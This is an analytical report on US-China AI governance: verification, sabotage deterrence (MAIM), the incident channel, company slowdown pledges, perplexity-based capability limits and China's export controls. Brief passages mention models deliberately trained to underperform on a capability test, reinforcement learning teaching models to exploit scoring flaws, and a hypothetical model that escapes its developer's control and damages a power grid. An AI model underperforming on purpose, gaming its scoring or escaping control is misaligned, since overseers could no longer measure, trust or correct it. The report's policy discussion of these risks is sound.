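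*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) suggests that research now could reduce both the cost of checks and the risk of exposing secrets. It is much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Inspectors can return to a data centre because it stays in one place, but few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones.

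### From estimates to tests

Most of these methods are still proposals. Scher and Thiergart believe governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because on-site inspectors can often do the job of missing technology. But they say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research and development. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one to two years. Its author has recommended grants for organisations building it, so he knows the field but may also be hopeful about their work.

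Such estimates are good enough for choosing which methods to fund, but a government cannot use them to predict how often a determined cheat would succeed, because the engineers who make them have not faced a team with a state's resources trying to beat the system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes a well-funded team of this kind, which would control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes.

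It would take many trials to show that inspectors can reliably find hidden chips. If they found the chips in all of 20 exercises, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would need about 300 successes in a row to bring that figure below 1 per cent. Governments could test monitoring hardware that many times in a laboratory, but they could hardly search a whole country that often. For country-wide searches, they would have to rely on a few exercises and on several methods that are unlikely to fail together.

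### Sanctions, chip denial and a return to racing

Detection deters a state only if that state expects others to respond. Sanctions are the easiest response to organise, but they work slowly. A government that expects superintelligence within a year may accept several years of economic damage to get it.

Chip denial limits what a cheating state can build next, but leaves it the chips it already has. A secret project that plans to finish using a million chips it has already hidden does not need any more. Denial also works mainly against China, because China cannot cut the United States off from Taiwan's chip factories.

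The threat to punish cheating also has to be believable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes an American government choosing between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between. If Washington lifts chip controls in return for trade concessions, Beijing may expect to bargain its way out of a penalty for cheating too.

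The honest parties could resume their own development instead. This needs no agreement from other countries, and a leader with far more compute might soon be ahead again. As in Gan's model, though, the threat is hard to believe if the honest parties fear a race too much to restart it.

Every step in responding to cheating uses up some of the time before the follower overtakes the leader. If the follower needs twelve months to overtake, and the leader takes five months to detect the project, two to confirm the evidence and two to agree on an answer, three months remain. Sanctions would probably come too late. Resuming its own development might just work if the leader could restart within a month. With so little time left, a government might consider attacking the project.

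### The threat of sabotage

This threat is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They expect that major powers would sabotage a rival's project before the rival gained sole control of superintelligence, since it might then be able to defeat them without fear of nuclear retaliation. They also expect that, knowing this, no state would try to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

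The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the victim would strike back. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished, starting with mild measures such as cyber attacks and threatening stronger ones. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends that governments discuss in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and check on one another's projects. Its clearest warning sign is AI that does AI research entirely on its own.

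Delaney divides the argument into three claims. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America had a monopoly on superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. It would be 39 per cent if each estimate were ten points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

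A threat of sabotage may also give a racing state too little reason to stop. Researchers at the RAND Corporation object that a state that stops loses its project, just as it would in a successful attack. If sabotage fails 30 per cent of the time, continuing leaves the state a 30 per cent chance of success. The threat therefore works better if stopping also brings a reward, such as its rival stopping too.

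AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are easier to count than new methods, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may come in sudden jumps and happen at many companies and sites. Spying on a project also looks much like stealing from it, so spying could itself raise tensions.

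A state that relied on poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being close to superintelligence, and intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would then attack a harmless project 68 per cent of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself. States would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings and small first steps. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. The United States has never said precisely which cyber attack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. They add that, in most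 forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

The reply makes a convincing case that the danger exists anyway, but a weaker one on how states would see what their rivals are doing. Small first steps help after a false alarm because the accused state can still open its data centres to show that it is innocent, but only if it is willing and the inspectors have methods that work. Delaney likewise thinks that a standoff could last for years only with sound verification. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe the threat of sabotage as a route towards verified agreements.

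MAIM also conflicts with efforts to stop AI from spreading. It works best if rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, so Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would support it. But a rival that can easily enter a project can also steal its weights. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by securing the weights while leaving the buildings and chips open to attack, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

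## What governments and companies have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither had publicly accepted a limit on the models its companies may build or release, though the heads of some American AI companies had spoken in favour of slowing down. The binding rules on AI exports are national, and each government can change its own without asking the other.

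| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding on |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to new talks on AI safety | Nobody |
| September | Heads of AI companies support a slowdown | Nobody |
| 25 September | Trump and Xi end a summit in Washington with plans for an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Nobody |
| 16 October | China proposes controls on exporting 23 AI technologies | Chinese exporters, who have to register exports until the final list takes effect |
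| 19 November | The US rule on chips in overseas data centres takes effect | Exporters of advanced chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, by the American account | Nobody |
| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on capability | Nobody |

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors". He added that China was willing to talk because the United States was in the lead, as quoted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he describes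 putting American best practices and values into the rules and then rolling them out to the world.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the United States kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

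Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Military officials met to discuss crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

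The American document calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's list still calls them an AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the two governments are negotiating over systems far beyond human ability.

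Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" from the summit with Xi (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

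A day later, Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military agreement. The accounts are compatible, but Washington will find it hard to hold Beijing to a promise it has not described in the same terms.

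Even in Bessent's version, the promise covers only how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop either country from training a more capable model or publishing its weights. Xi and President Biden made a similar but narrower promise in 2024, when they agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### A warning channel without published rules

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained publicly what would count as an AI incident. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, discussed the question in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). It cited an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

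The article suggests that they first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which events a country must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. The article also calls for China to take a full part in AI discussions and for more countries to have a say. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan to write American values into the rules and offer them to everyone else.

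Bessent himself gave less detail in a November speech in New York. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The two governments would also compare how they test advanced models before release, but would not commit to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

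China has also said little about the talks. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next exchange as planned for that month.

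The rules matter because a government may prefer to hide an accident. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of a model, which then damages an American power company's network. If Beijing stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington traces the damage to China and mistakes it for an attack, in which case Beijing loses 50 points. If Beijing admits the accident, it loses 5 points through embarrassment and lost secrets. The average loss from silence is 10 points, so Beijing should report the accident. If that chance is only 5 per cent, the average loss from silence is 2.5 points, and Beijing should keep quiet.

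A voluntary channel is therefore most useful for accidents that the other side would probably notice anyway. It also works only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The companies' pledges and the antitrust suit

In early September, the leaders of several American AI companies publicly supported slowing development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats their statements as new commitments, but such commitments are much weaker than contracts or laws. A company can decide later that its safeguards are good enough, or that a rival has left it no choice.

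Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because customers may pay more for a worse product. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies coordinated. But to slow down together, companies would have to discuss release dates, training plans and what each would do if another stopped cooperating, and antitrust lawyers usually advise competitors to avoid such discussions.

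Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust waiver would let American companies coordinate without risking a lawsuit at home, but it would not bring Chinese developers into the agreement. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the same limit for every company, because the companies would then not need an agreement with one another. Such a law would still apply mainly to the leading country's own industry.

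### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

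A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each next token before seeing it. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

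Perplexity has some advantages over an ordinary benchmark. It usually improves steadily as developers train larger models on more data, and testers can calculate it on newly written text that no model has seen.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. After the main stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A model can become much better at writing software this way without getting better at predicting a newspaper article. It can also do more when it has tools, more time to work, or other models to work with.

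Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. For example, suppose a model gives a passage a total probability of 2^−100. If its developer divides the passage into 50 tokens, the perplexity is 2^(100/50), or 4. Dividing it into 25 longer tokens raises the perplexity to 2^(100/25), or 16, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Testers can fix this by calculating the score per character, but they would find it harder to tell whether a developer had deliberately trained a model to do badly on the test.

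He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since this could make their models more capable without passing the limit. It could also make the models more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in how developers score its work.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have its own reasons to resist a rival's measure, but its objections are strong because they follow largely from how perplexity works. They are weaker against the general idea of evolving limits, since companies could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, research and long tasks, although each added test would give them more to agree on.

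### A follower outside the arrangement

A voluntary agreement between American companies would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. If the American companies paused at a limit, Moonshot could catch up within a few months if it kept up its pace, or in about a year if it depends heavily on copying. The leaders would therefore give up fairly little by pausing briefly, but they could lose their lead if they paused for a year or more.

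If an outsider came close, the companies could either let the outsider pass them or resume development, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. They could also invite it to join, but a Chinese company would probably want access to chips in return, and only governments can offer that. The US government could tighten chip controls to slow the outsider. The companies could each protect their own models from distillation, but if they agreed among themselves to refuse service to a competitor, they might face another antitrust suit.

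Outsiders could easily check open-weight models, because anyone with enough chips can download the weights and calculate a model's perplexity or test it for dangerous skills. The leading American models are closed, so a Chinese company asked to accept the same limit would have to trust its rivals' figures or insist on independent testing.

Mistral is far enough behind that a limit at the frontier would do it little harm today. It would be at more risk later, when it might have to meet safety requirements that larger American companies had based on their own methods.

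### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes what the draft covers:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Deploys a restricted model overseas | Controlled |
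| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Shares technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases | Exempt |
| Exports open-source technology | Simplified licensing |

Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

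The draft is some evidence that China has begun to think like a supplier. The commerce ministry said one of the draft's aims was to prevent misuse, though most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A licensing system would also give officials a list of sensitive technologies and a legal way to stop an export, both of which China would need to carry out a non-proliferation agreement.

But the draft leaves open-source release, the main way Chinese models spread, largely unrestricted. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite the model's hacking ability, less than three weeks after the ministry announced the draft. The controls would cover a Chinese company installing a restricted closed model in a foreign customer's data centre, but would not stop a criminal group from downloading a capable open one.

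This pattern suggests that China cares more about keeping valuable know-how at home and gaining leverage against American controls than about keeping dangerous capabilities from others. The June order in the United States took nearly the opposite approach by treating foreigners' remote use of two American models as an export. To build a joint system, the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI export.

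China could still change course quickly. For example, the commerce ministry could keep simplified licensing for most open-source technology but require a full review of any model that testing shows has dangerous hacking skills. Such a rule would be much stronger evidence of a shared interest in limiting the spread of AI, because it would restrict some of China's most successful companies.

### How far the two governments might go

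Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and help rivals avoid misreading each other. She argues that they are not arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two, or include enforcement or verification.

Lonergan sees the US and Chinese governments as torn between wanting to lead in AI and fearing that it could contribute to a nuclear crisis. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. But China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Its leaders also worry about what AI could do to the Communist Party's hold on power.

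Other analysts also favour starting small. In May, the Carnegie Endowment judged a grand bargain unrealistic, which still fits the public record. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) supports regular contact before an emergency. Former American officials told Chow that talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives the United States a good reason to attend, but it may make China more guarded, for the same reason that states resist inspections.

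In his Caixin article, Abiri (2026) proposes that the next talks address what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would place more demands on companies than a warning channel does, because they would apply before anything had gone wrong. They could begin without inspectors if each government wrote its own rules and told the other about them, but neither could then be sure that the other enforced its rules.

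Keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals looks like an easier goal, since neither government gains from arming them. It was part of Bessent's plan in May, and China's account of the September summit mentions preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. But open-weight release makes models available to these groups. China would have to restrict some releases, and its companies would lose customers abroad. The United States would also have to restrict releases of American models such as Amazon's Ergo once they reached the same level.

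What the two presidents have agreed to in public is weak evidence of whether they would accept limits, because they gave up so little by agreeing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that both governments are serious about limits. Serious governments would agree to a dialogue 95 per cent of the time and others 80 per cent of the time, since talks also please markets and voters. An agreement to talk would then raise the chance that they are serious only to 23 per cent. If they instead let each other test models before release, which serious governments would do half the time and others 5 per cent of the time, the chance would rise to 71 per cent.

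Private talks may have gone further than the public record shows. In 1962 the United States promised to remove its missiles from Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, and the public did not learn of the promise for years. Trump and Xi may also have reasons to keep an offer on AI quiet, especially one that their own companies or security officials would oppose. Public statements can also overstate how firm an understanding is, as Bessent's account of Shenzhen may do.

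Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to deal with tariffs because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy.
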